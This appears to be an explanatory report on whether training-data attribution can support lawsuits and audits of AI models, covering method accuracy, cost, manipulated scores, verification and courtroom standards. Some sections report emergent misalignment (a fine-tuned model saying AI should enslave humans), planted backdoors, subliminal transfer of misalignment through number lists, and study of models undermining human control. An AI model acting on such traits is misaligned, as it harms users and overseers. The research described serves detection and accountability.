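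The rankings of individual texts were also inconsistent between runs. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), the new ranking had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old one. If a developer has lost its seed, an expert who repeats the training on the same data may therefore learn almost nothing about the original model from the scores for individual articles.

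Results for whole types of data were more stable. Most of the arithmetic in the training data came in four formats, and these consistently supplied most of the texts with extreme scores, both helpful and harmful. The researchers also removed each format in turn. Without worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of data at random. Removing each of the other formats reduced the number solved by between 4 and 22. The worked examples were written in the same format as the test, which probably explains part of the difference. Still, these results are more encouraging for an auditor who wants to know about one employer's records as a group than for a novelist with one book.

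Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, looked for the causes of such errors in methods that follow a training run step by step. One cause is a simple mismatch. The formulas they studied assume plain gradient descent, but most developers use an optimizer called AdamW, which remembers earlier gradients and scales the update for each weight separately. Correcting the formula for AdamW raised the correlation with retraining substantially:

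| Model | Assuming plain gradient descent | Corrected for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 to 0.48 | 0.73 to 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.16 to 0.33 | 0.28 to 0.67 |

The ranges cover different learning rates, and the lowest rate gave the best result for both models. Deng and colleagues found that errors grow with the learning rate and with the amount of training that follows the item, so estimates should be worst for an article that the developer used early in a long pretraining run. Their retraining test was also narrower than a "but for" question because it left the item out of only one update, and an article may appear in several.

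They also derived a formula that estimates the error in each score without retraining. On small networks that recognise handwritten digits, its estimates correlated with the true errors at 0.83–0.89. If it worked equally well on language models, an expert could tell a court which scores to distrust.

### Finding the right documents

To test only whether a method finds the documents responsible for a model's behavior, researchers can plant those documents themselves and avoid most of the retraining. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark based partly on this idea. One of its tasks hides fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and tests whether each method can find them. A perfect method would score 1, and random guessing would score less than 0.01. In a harder version, some of the harmless conversations are polite refusals of unsafe requests.

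| Method, on Llama 3.1 8B | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the model's internal states | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| LESS, a gradient method | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Plain comparison of gradients | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier that does no attribution | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The attribution methods often mistook refusals for unsafe examples because the two look alike. In a lawsuit, this error could lead an expert to blame a chatbot's abuse on the examples the developer had added to prevent it. EK-FAC is missing from the table because Jiao and colleagues couldn't scale it to a model with eight billion weights.

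Gradient methods did better at tracing facts, though no method was best on every task. Jiao and colleagues changed names in the training documents, for example from Microsoft to Google, so that a search for matching words would often fail. On the same Llama model, the word search BM25 placed 31% of the relevant documents in its top 50, and gradient similarity placed 63%. Comparing the model's internal states also placed 63% in the top 50, and probably needs about half as much computation as gradient similarity, based on the benchmark's estimates for another task.

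In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested how well the source of a particular answer can be identified, which is closer to what a publisher wants. They invented 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist, trained nine models of up to eight billion weights on them, and asked the models questions. They also trained a program to match answers with sources. On average, it put a correct source in its top ten for 52% of questions, compared with 37% for the best text search. Its rate was 77% for plain questions but only 18% for indirect ones, which hint at the subject without naming it.

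Even the 77% probably overstates how well the method would work in litigation. The program learned from thousands of answers whose sources were known, which an outside claimant wouldn't have, and it searched thousands of documents instead of billions. Li and colleagues describe it as an aid for human auditors and warn against using it to assign legal or causal responsibility automatically.

### Recording gradients during training

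Nautival measured how much time Traceprop adds to training by saving compressed gradients. Traceprop added 2.6% to the fine-tuning time of a model with one billion weights, compared with 10.7% for the best single-pass version of LogIX, a rival tool. At 6.9 billion weights, Traceprop added 11.3% and LogIX added 27.0%. The two models used different number formats, so the rise from 2.6% to 11.3% cannot be used to reliably predict the added time for larger models.

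Traceprop's attribution scores reached an LDS of 0.64 on a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models), matching LogIX. Nautival then tested a model with 160 million weights, fine-tuned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The best LDS was 0.07, and no method's result was distinguishable from noise. Nautival suggests that the model had already learned most of what it needed before fine-tuning, so no single review made much difference. The same problem would arise with a chatbot fine-tuned on a publisher's articles about events it had already learned about from other sources.

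Attribution also had no advantage at finding mislabelled examples. A common approach is to score each example's influence on itself, since a wrong label often forces the model to memorise the example. But if $g$ is the example's gradient, the simplest such score is

$$g^{\top} g = \lVert g \rVert^2,$$

which is just the squared length of the gradient. It ranks the examples exactly as their gradient lengths do, and both scored 0.79 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. A more elaborate attribution score got 0.78. Nautival also planted backdoors, meaning training examples that teach a model to misbehave when it sees a trigger. Comparing the model's internal states found them more easily than any of the attribution scores did.

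### The cost of scoring trillions of tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 29 billion chunks of 512 tokens. The storage an expert needs depends on how much of each chunk's gradient she keeps.

| Stored for each chunk | Size per chunk | Total | Time to read it once at 10 GB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 numbers (Traceprop's smallest version) | 2 KB | 60 terabytes | 1.7 hours |
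| 20,000 numbers | 40 KB | 1.2 petabytes | 33 hours |
| 4,096 numbers for each of 560 weight matrices | 4.6 MB | 134 petabytes | 5 months |
| The whole gradient | 140 GB | 4 billion terabytes | 13,000 years |

Sixty terabytes fits on a few hard disks, but heavy compression causes false matches. Suppose the expert scores how closely the directions of two gradients match, on a scale from −1 to 1. If she compresses each gradient to $k$ numbers, the typical error for two unrelated gradients is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.044 for 512 numbers. Among 29 billion unrelated chunks, the largest error would be about 6.5 times the typical one if the errors behaved like independent noise. A chunk unrelated to the answer would then score about 0.29 and might rank above the real source. With 20,000 numbers per chunk, the largest error would be about 0.05.

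Computing the gradients is harder than storing them. Computing a separate gradient for every chunk takes at least about as much computation as training the model did, which would cost about $14 million at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. Saving gradients during the original run would avoid that second pass. If Traceprop's 11.3% overhead applied, saving them would add about $1.6 million, but nobody has measured the overhead for a full pretraining run of this size. MAGIC would need a pass costing more than $14 million for every disputed output.

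Checking the scores would cost far more, because calculating an LDS takes hundreds of retrained models. Training 400 versions of Llama 3.1 70B would cost about $5.6 billion. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on small models and assume it holds for large ones. With Traceprop, for example, the 2.6% and the LDS of 0.64 come from different models because Nautival could not afford to retrain the larger one hundreds of times.

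That assumption may be wrong, because the best method failed as soon as the training run became long, and commercial models train for far longer. Attribution might be easier in some respects on larger models. In DataDignity, the trained program's advantage over text search was largest on the larger models, but those had at most eight billion weights, and the task was finding sources, not predicting the result of an ablation.

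Even a perfect LDS on the right model can miss the joint effects of data, because it tests only sums of individual scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that groups of data can have quite different joint effects and still get the same individual scores. Suppose four publishers' archives all describe an event. Each archive has a Shapley value of 1/4 whether the model can learn about the event from any one of them or only from all four together. A court deciding whether one publisher's archive made a difference would want to know which was the case.

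### Two experts with two rankings

Without a retraining test, a court might hope that different methods agree. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods on seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on five datasets and used every method to score 1,000 random documents from each dataset. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate programs that compare meaning, and word overlap.

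Agreement between families of methods was low on every model. The rankings from gradients had almost no correlation with those from programs that compare meaning. Schoenegger and Roth also checked how often one method's scores predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Between families, only word overlap and comparison of meaning predicted each other correctly more than 65% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a family.

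Even within the gradient family, methods that correct for curvature had almost no rank correlation with those that don't, although the results of each could predict the other's well. This may be because the prediction test fits a separate formula for each query, and the formula can reverse the order. Two methods that ranked the documents in exactly opposite ways would then count as predicting each other perfectly. Two experts using such methods in court could therefore disagree about whether the same article was the most helpful or the most harmful.

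Suppose Like Company's expert compares texts by meaning and ranks the dolphin article near the top, while Google's expert uses gradients and ranks it in the middle. Both may have applied a published method correctly. Neither can cite this study to show that the other is wrong, because the study measured whether methods agree, not whether they are accurate. The judge would need to ask each expert how well their method predicted the results of retraining, and on what kind of model.

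Low agreement between methods also makes it easier to choose a method for the result it gives. If an expert tried one method from each of the four families, and the rankings were unrelated, an irrelevant article would have a 19% chance of reaching the top 5% of at least one list. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the desired claim. An expert who reports one ranking should therefore disclose the others she computed.

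### Tracing biased and misaligned behaviour

A regulator may care more about why a model treats people unfairly or gives dangerous advice than about where a fact came from. Such behavior may have no source text. A hiring model that marks down women's applications may have learned to do so from thousands of ordinary decisions, none of which mentions women.

The expert first has to turn the behaviour into a number. For the hiring model, she could use the average score of men's applications minus the average score of comparable women's applications. She can then compute the influence of each past decision on that gap and add up the influence scores for each employer. For a chatbot's free-form answers, Quirke and colleagues describe collecting many answers, having a second model grade the severity of the misbehaviour in each one, and using the grades to weight the gradients. The result then depends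 on the grader as well as the attribution method.

This approach has had some success with emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad data starts to misbehave much more widely. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on code with hidden security flaws, sometimes praised dictators or said that AI should enslave humans. Quirke and colleagues report that Jaburi and others used Bergson to trace such behaviour to training examples and removed the highest-scoring ones. This reduced the misalignment about as much as filtering the data with WildGuard, and in some cases more.

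That is better evidence than a ranking alone, because the researchers removed the data and saw the behaviour change. It also needs far fewer training runs than an LDS. Quirke and colleagues ran a similar test on a model with seven billion weights, which they fine-tuned on 130 million tokens, mostly related to biosecurity. Removing the 10% of tokens with the highest influence raised the model's loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. An expert could run the same comparison for one disputed behaviour with a handful of fine-tuning runs. It would show that the removed group as a whole affected the behaviour, but not that each item in it did.

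### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Sometimes the data responsible for a behaviour has no visible connection to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the lists alone. When they asked this copy for its favourite animal, its answer was owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

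The same thing happened with misalignment. The researchers made a teacher model misaligned by training it on insecure code, had it write lists of numbers, and deleted numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A student model trained on the remaining lists gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, while students trained on lists from ordinary models did so less than 1% of the time. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

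A short derivation shows why the shared starting point matters. Let $d$ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let $J$ describe how the model's outputs on the number task change with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $Jd$. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $\eta J^{\top}Jd$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Multiplying the two changes gives

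$$d^{\top}\,(\eta J^{\top}J d) = \eta\,\lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The result is never negative, so copying the teacher's numbers can't move the student away from the change that produced the trait, and usually moves it closer. The calculation doesn't depend on the subject of the task. The argument fails with a different base model, because the same weights have different functions there.

Methods that compare wording or meaning can't detect the connection here, because a list of numbers doesn't resemble a remark about owls. Gradient methods could in principle, since they measure how the lists change the weights. But the owl experiment used 10,000 lists, and the influence of any one of them may be too small to separate from noise. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect depends mostly on a few tokens, at points where teacher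 models with different traits would have written different numbers. Finding those tokens requires access to the teachers.

Suppose a company buys synthetic training data and its model turns out to be biased. The company's experts could read every line of the data without finding anything wrong. They would have a better chance of finding the cause if they had a provenance record naming the model that generated the data. They could then have an unbiased version of that model generate a replacement set, fine-tune on each set several times, and compare the results.

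## Manipulated attributions and ways to verify them

The wrong scores described so far were unintentional. In a lawsuit or royalty scheme, however, someone usually gains from a wrong score and often controls part of the calculation.

A developer may want a publisher's influence to look small. The developer runs the training, chooses which saved version of the model to hand over, and may hold the only copy of the data. A data owner whose pay depends on her works' influence controls only those works, but she can change them before delivering them. An expert witness may never handle the model's weights or the data, but she chooses the attribution method and its settings. Researchers have tested what dishonest developers and data owners can achieve, but only on small models.

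### Data owners who inflate their share

*Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studies a setting where a developer regularly retrains its model on new data and pays contributors according to their data's influence. For each test item, the 100 most influential training items earn a fixed amount. In most of the image experiments, a dishonest contributor supplied 100 of about 11,000 training images and made changes to them that people could hardly see.

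With the original images, the contributor earned about 1% of the payments, roughly in proportion to the number of images. With the altered ones, it earned between 1.8% and 6.7%. If the developer paid out €1 million, the contributor would get €18,000 to €67,000 instead of about €10,000, and the other contributors would get less. Random alterations of the same size made little difference. In a test on a small language model trained on Shakespeare, a contributor that supplied 20 of the 6,274 passages raised its share from 0.35% to 0.92%.

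The contributor never saw the model's weights, the other contributors' data or the scores. In some of the attacks, the contributor knew what kind of data and training method the developer used. Others, including the one on Shakespeare, required only answers from an earlier version of the model. All of them relied on most of the training data staying the same between versions.

The attacks work because unusual items tend to have high influence. If a model predicts an item badly, the item's gradient is large, and the influence formula multiplies by that gradient. The resulting scores may be accurate, though. One experiment used Shapley values, which come from retraining, and the contributor's share still doubled or nearly tripled, so the altered images may really have changed the model more than the originals would have. If so, a more accurate attribution method wouldn't help, and the developer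 would need a payment rule that doesn't reward influence alone.

The same doubt applies to *federated learning*, in which participants such as hospitals train a shared model without handing over their records. Each participant trains on its own data and sends the changed weights to a server, which combines them and estimates how much each participant contributed. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which the lowest-scoring of ten participants mixed a small amount of artificial data into its own. To do this, the participant needed only the shared model, which every participant receives, and a ready-made image generator.

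Across nine combinations of dataset and network, this participant rose from last place to between second and seventh. In the most extreme case, its share of the credit grew from 5.5% to 16.8%. Participants that already ranked high had less to gain.

Gao and colleagues describe the shared model's accuracy as preserved. It stayed within four percentage points of the honest run in seven of the nine cases, fell by 4.4 points in one and rose by 7.1 in another. The artificial data covered categories missing from the participant's own records, and the rise suggests that it may sometimes have been useful. But a group of hospitals paying for data on patients with rare diseases would presumably object to paying for generated images.

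A standard defence against sabotage discards any update that looks unlike the others. It caught the manipulator in at most 2% of rounds, compared with the 10% expected from picking a participant at random. According to Gao and colleagues, nobody has yet designed a defence for this kind of attribution.

### Developers who train for the scores they want

*Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) studies a dishonest party with full control of training. The party tried to move a randomly chosen training image to first place in the influence ranking without making the model noticeably less accurate. On three image datasets, it succeeded for 64%, 74% and 88% of the images when the model could lose no more than three points of accuracy, and for 85% to 94% when it could lose up to about six.

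Checking a model's accuracy can't rule out manipulated attributions. A classifier labels an image correctly whether it gives the right answer a probability of 60% or 99%. Yadav and colleagues used logistic regression, a simple type of model in which the gradient is proportional to the probability given to the wrong answer. That probability is 40% in the first case and 1% in the second, so the gradient is 40 times larger in the first. Two models can therefore classify every image identically and still produce very different influence rankings.

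Yadav and colleagues proved that the scores of some items can't be manipulated in this way, whatever the model. They also showed that anyone who invents scores risks being caught, because honest scores for a simple model all come from one formula, which leaves a mathematical pattern in the table of results. An auditor who can submit her own test items can check for the pattern with a number of queries proportional to the number of features in the data. For a language model with billions of weights, the pattern would probably be too loose to be useful.

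An auditor would need access to the training process or its logs to detect a model trained to produce particular attribution scores. None of these experiments used a large language model, and developers usually finish training before anyone sues. A more realistic worry is that a developer saves dozens of versions of the model and gives the opposing side's expert the one with the most favorable scores.

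### Choosing the method that gives the right answer

An expert can get a convenient score without falsifying anything, because different families of methods produce almost unrelated rankings and each method has its own settings. She also decides how to word the query, which saved version of the model to use, how much damping to add and whether to score whole articles or paragraphs. Once she has computed gradient scores, she can rank them by absolute size or from most helpful to most harmful, as Schoenegger and Roth point out. An article with a large negative score would be near the top of the first list and at the bottom of the second.

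Four attribution methods applied to five saved versions of a model give twenty rankings. If the rankings were independent, an irrelevant article would have a 64% chance of reaching the top 5% of at least one, compared with 19% for four rankings. The real chance is lower because some of the rankings would be similar, but a judge who sees only one ranking can't estimate it.

Medical researchers have a similar problem with clinical trials, and they address it by registering their plans before they see any results. An attribution expert could do the same with a protocol that specifies the behaviour, the data, the method, the software version, every setting, and the result that would count as a finding. She could deposit a hash of the protocol with the court to prove when she wrote it.

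A developer has the weights and the data, so it can try every attribution method in private and then propose the protocol that suits it, which a publisher usually can't do. A protocol is therefore most convincing if both sides agreed on the settings before either had run anything, or if the side that couldn't try methods beforehand chose them. The agreement should also include an accuracy test, such as retraining a small model, because two parties can agree on a method that doesn't work.

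If the expert discloses all her runs, the other side can correct for them. With twenty rankings, it could require an article to reach the top 0.25% of a list instead of the top 5%. This keeps the chance of a false finding at or below 5%, however similar the rankings are. But the other side will find it hard to verify that she has disclosed every run unless she worked on a machine that logged them all. The court-ordered sandbox in the OpenAI litigation could in principle have provided such a record, but only if someone other than OpenAI had kept the logs.

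### Checking scores without recomputing them

Even honestly computed scores may require too much computation for anyone else to reproduce. Ilyas and colleagues trained three million small networks to compute datamodels for a single image dataset. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) presents an interactive proof that lets a party with little computing power check scores computed by a party with much more.

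The obvious check is to retrain the model on a few random subsets of the data and compare the results with the scores' predictions. This measures the error but doesn't show whether better scores were possible. For example, if each random subset has a 50% chance of including each of the three interchangeable dolphin articles, the best additive score is 0.25 per article, which still leaves an average squared error of 0.0625. A developer that pays publishers by score could halve its payments by halving every score, and the error would rise only to 0.074. A publisher who measured 0.074 couldn't tell whether the developer had cheated unless she knew that 0.0625 was possible.

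Saunshi and colleagues found a way to estimate the best possible error in 2022 without finding the best scores. It uses pairs of subsets that partly overlap. Let $\rho$ be the degree of overlap, from 0 for unrelated subsets to 1 for identical ones, and let $h(\rho)$ be the average product of the two results. Then

$$h(\rho) = B_0 + B_1\rho + B_2\rho^2 + \dots,$$

where $B_0$ is the baseline, $B_1$ comes from items that act separately, and the later terms come from items that act in combination. Additive scores can't capture combinations, so the best possible error is $h(1) - B_0 - B_1$. For the dolphin articles,

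$$h(\rho) = \frac{49 + 3\rho + 3\rho^2 + \rho^3}{64},$$

which gives 4/64, or 0.0625. In practice, one estimates $h$ at a few values of $\rho$ and fits a curve.

The proof then works as follows:

1. The developer and the checker agree on the training data, the architecture, the training procedure and the behaviour to measure.
2. The checker sends the developer a long list of random subsets with a random seed for each, and secretly marks some of them.
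3. The developer trains a model on every subset and returns all the models along with its scores.
4. The checker retrains the marked models herself and rejects the scores if any of them doesn't match.
5. She uses the returned models to estimate the best possible error. She also trains some models on fresh subsets to measure the actual error of the scores, and accepts the scores only if the two errors are close.

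If the developer faked 1% of the models and a verifier checked 1,000 of them, the chance of missing every fake would be about 1 in 23,000. A developer that faked only a few models might not be caught, but Karchmer and colleagues prove that so few fakes can't change the estimate much.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest acceptable gap between the error of the submitted scores and the lowest possible error, and let $\delta$ be the acceptable chance of failure. A developer that follows the rules and submits the best scores passes with probability at least $1-\delta$. Scores with a gap above $\varepsilon$ pass with probability at most $\delta$, even if the developer has unlimited computing power. The number of models the checker has to train is proportional to $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ and doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

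The checker's cost is small only compared with the developer's. To catch the halved dolphin scores, the checker would need an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.01, which means about $1/\varepsilon^2 = 10{,}000$ training runs. That is feasible for a tiny classifier, but for Llama 3.1 70B, at \$14 million per run, it would cost about \$140 billion.

The guarantee also covers the scores as a whole and says little about any one publisher. If each subset contains half the data, the gap is

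$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_i (w_i - w_i^*)^2,$$

where $w_i$ is the developer's score for item $i$ and $w_i^*$ the best one. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, one publisher's score could be wrong by 0.2 and still pass. If a publisher's true score was 0.02 and the developer reported zero, the gap would be only 0.0001, and catching it would take on the order of 100 million retrained models.

The proof also assumes that training with the same seed gives the same model, or one close enough to recognise. An honest developer can fail if it used an inaccurate influence method and the checker set a strict $\varepsilon$. That is arguably an advantage, since the checker compares the scores with actual retraining. But in the first step the two sides only agree on the training data, so a developer could follow the whole procedure honestly with a dataset it never used for its commercial model.

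### Proving what data the developer used

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses that problem with a "proof of training data". Before training, the developer hashes every data item and combines the hashes into a seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single letter in one article would change the whole order. This makes it extremely hard for the developer to find a different dataset later that fits the same training run.

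The developer saves checkpoints during training and afterwards gives them to a verifier, along with the data and the code. A model usually predicts a text best just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. The verifier therefore tests whether each checkpoint is better at predicting the data the developer claims to have just used than at predicting data held back from training. If she samples 1% of the data, her tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the training run, which would cost about $180,000 for Llama 3.1 70B. She can also re-run a suspicious segment by training one checkpoint on the declared data and checking whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. An exact match is unlikely because of small differences in how the hardware calculates.

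On GPT-2, these checks exposed invented checkpoints, records stitched together from two training runs, and claims of training on more data than the developer had used. Choi and colleagues saw the same fading advantage in other models with up to a billion weights.

Hidden extra data was harder to find. The researchers added undeclared text to one of 18 segments, either 50% more of the same kind or 5% of a different kind. Testing the declared data didn't reveal the addition, since a verifier can't test for texts she doesn't know about. The segment still stood out because the weights had changed unusually far, and re-running it confirmed the problem. But a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would go unnoticed, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations.

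So the method is weakest at detecting a tiny addition such as one hidden news story, which is what Like Company would need it to do. It is better suited to a developer that wants to show it trained mostly on licensed data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a similar check for a data trust, an organisation that would supply training data on agreed terms. The trust would re-run parts of the training to verify that a company hadn't first trained on a private scrape.

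The developer has to fix the seed before training, so the full method can't be applied to most existing models. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own training data. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily for chatbots. If the records exist, an expert could also use the verified checkpoints and data order for attribution methods that follow the training run, such as MAGIC.

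### Hardware and cryptography

Choi and colleagues assume that the developer will trust the verifier with its data and weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a way to avoid needing that trust. Both sides would use a computer cluster with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The verifier would hold only hashes of the files. The developer would load the files onto the cluster, which would run the checks without revealing the files to the verifier.

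In a related method, hardware attestation, a chip with a built-in secret key signs a statement of which software it is running, and the software can add hashes of its input and output. Nvidia introduced a version of this for AI chips with its H100. The signature can be trusted only if the key stays secret, and the developer often owns the machine or can get physical access to it. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company showed that they could extract such keys from recent Intel and AMD server systems with equipment costing less than $1,000.

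A zero-knowledge proof of training instead uses mathematics to show that the developer carried out the stated training procedure on data with a given hash, without revealing the data or the weights. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues demonstrated one such system, Kaizen, on an image classifier with ten million weights, which was large for such proofs. Checking the proof took a fraction of a second, but producing it took about 15 minutes for each training step. At that rate, proving a run of 30,518 steps, as long as the one on which MAGIC failed, would take 318 days for a model of that size, and Llama 3.1 70B has 7,000 times as many weights as the classifier.

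Faster proofs wouldn't make an inaccurate attribution method accurate. A developer could prove that it had run EK-FAC correctly, but EK-FAC did little better than guessing in the test on GPT-2. In Yadav and colleagues' experiments, the influence calculation was done correctly and the manipulation happened during training, so a proof that covered only the calculation would have certified the manipulated scores. Karchmer and colleagues give a similar reason for not relying on general cryptographic proofs, which can show that a computation was performed but not that the resulting scores are good.

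### Evaluators inside the companies

A judge might prefer to send someone to inspect the company from inside. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The pledge covers "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models, as quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). In October, the company began giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

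Those redactions could be a serious problem for attribution evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR was free to disclose this. An attribution report would have to name datasets and describe training settings, and Anthropic says training information may be commercially sensitive, so the opposing expert might get a conclusion without the details she needed to check it.

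OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the agreements cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but thinks it falls short of that promise.

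METR's team at Anthropic is probably best placed to recheck an attribution. If the team can access the training data, it could search that data for a disputed work and recompute influence scores from the weights. Retraining would take a lot of computing time, which Anthropic would have to provide.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. The review is unlikely to involve searching the pretraining data. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project that is closer to a question about influence. Six people will spend four months investigating, among other things, whether training gives models an incentive to undermine human control. One way to find out would be an ablation that leaves out a suspect part of the training.

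Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. The same approach could work for a claim such as "removing this publisher's archive from the fine-tuning data doesn't change the answer". Evaluators could hold both sides to an agreed protocol and log every run.

A publisher suing Anthropic might not accept METR in that role. Gyges argues that METR isn't independent enough, partly because its staff have social ties to AI companies and partly because Anthropic can revoke its authority. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The publisher would also have had no say in choosing the evaluators and couldn't tell them which works to look for.

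## How courts test expert evidence of this kind

An American judge will want to know how reliable an attribution method is before a jury hears the result, whether METR's staff or a publisher's consultant computed it. The judge's decision depends largely on what the expert proposes to say. For example, a judge might let an expert testify that an article was in a developer's dataset, but not that the article caused a particular answer.

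### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a qualified expert give an opinion if it will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. Since December 2023, the text has also stated that the party offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. The Supreme Court had long required that, but many judges were leaving the requirements to the jury as questions of how much weight the testimony deserved, according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* by the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman (2026). The standard applies to the method, so a jury can hear a reliable method explained and still reject the expert's conclusion.

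The Supreme Court listed five factors for judging an expert's method in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Judges ask whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it. No single factor is decisive. Some state courts still look mainly at general acceptance.

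The evidence must also fit the dispute. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed PCBs, chemicals found in the transformers he repaired. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice injected with massive doses. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude their testimony because the gap between their data and their opinion was too wide. Meta's shortcut for judging small datasets could draw much the same objection, because it greatly enlarges their share of the training mixture.

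### DNA software and bite marks

Courts have already spent more than a decade arguing about software that interprets mixed DNA. A swab from a gun may carry DNA from three or four people, and programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele calculate a likelihood ratio:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{\Pr[\text{readings} \mid \text{the suspect contributed}]}{\Pr[\text{readings} \mid \text{he did not}]}.$$

Laboratories can check these programs by mixing DNA from known people. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reviewed such checks and accepted the method only for mixtures of DNA from at most three people, with the smallest contributor supplying at least 20%.

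In *United States v. Gissantaner*, the DNA analysis program STRmix estimated that the defendant had contributed about 7% of a three-person DNA mixture, and it calculated a likelihood ratio of 49 million in favour of his having contributed. The trial judge excluded the result, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision in 2021. The appeals court cited further validation, including a study in which STRmix wrongly favoured inclusion for fewer than 1% of some 300,000 people known not to have contributed.

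An attribution expert should be able to state a validation range in the same way. For MAGIC, the most accurate influence method, the range would be roughly fine-tuning runs on models with up to two billion weights, with about 1% of the examples removed. She couldn't state a range that includes the pretraining of a commercial chatbot.

Defendants also fought to see the programs' source code. In 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni, who now sits on Furman's committee, ordered New York City's laboratory to show a defence expert the code of its own DNA program. The expert found an undisclosed function that dropped some of the data from the calculation. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered similar access to TrueAllele's roughly 170,000 lines of code. Peer review of a formula doesn't reveal whether a program follows it, so an expert who buys attribution scores from a company that won't show its code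 takes a risk.

Courts accepted bite mark evidence before anyone had properly tested it. In *People v. Marx* (1975), a California appeals court admitted testimony that matched a suspect's teeth to a wound on the victim's nose, although the dentists had no established science to cite. The judges reasoned that jurors could look at the casts and photographs and judge the match for themselves. Other courts followed. Ray Krone was sentenced to death in Arizona in 1992, largely because of bite mark evidence, and DNA testing cleared him ten years later.

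In a study presented in 2015, 39 certified examiners reviewed the same 100 cases. They agreed unanimously in only four on whether there was enough evidence to judge if the injury was a human bite. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has since concluded that bite mark analysis lacks a sufficient scientific foundation.

Attribution tools typically print a chatbot's answer beside its supposed source. Jurors can see from this that the two texts are alike, but not whether the model would have answered differently without the source. The side-by-side display would still make the reasoning in *Marx* tempting.

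### Four kinds of testimony

Suppose the dolphin dispute reached an American court and four experts offered to testify. The likely rulings below are predictions.

| | Corpus search | Canary test | Ablation | Influence score, large commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Search for texts known to be in the data | Train models with and without canaries | Repeat the training runs | Needs retraining that nobody appears to have done |
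| Peer review | Published search algorithms | Published, but few studies | A standard experimental design | Extensive, mostly on small models |
| Error rate | Measurable | Limited in advance by the design | Calculable from repeated runs | Unknown |
| Standards | The parties must define a match | A sealed random draw | Runs and replacement data fixed beforehand | None for damping, layers or query |
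| General acceptance | Yes | Yes for the statistics, less for detection in large models | Yes, for the model tested | As a research tool, not as proof of cause |
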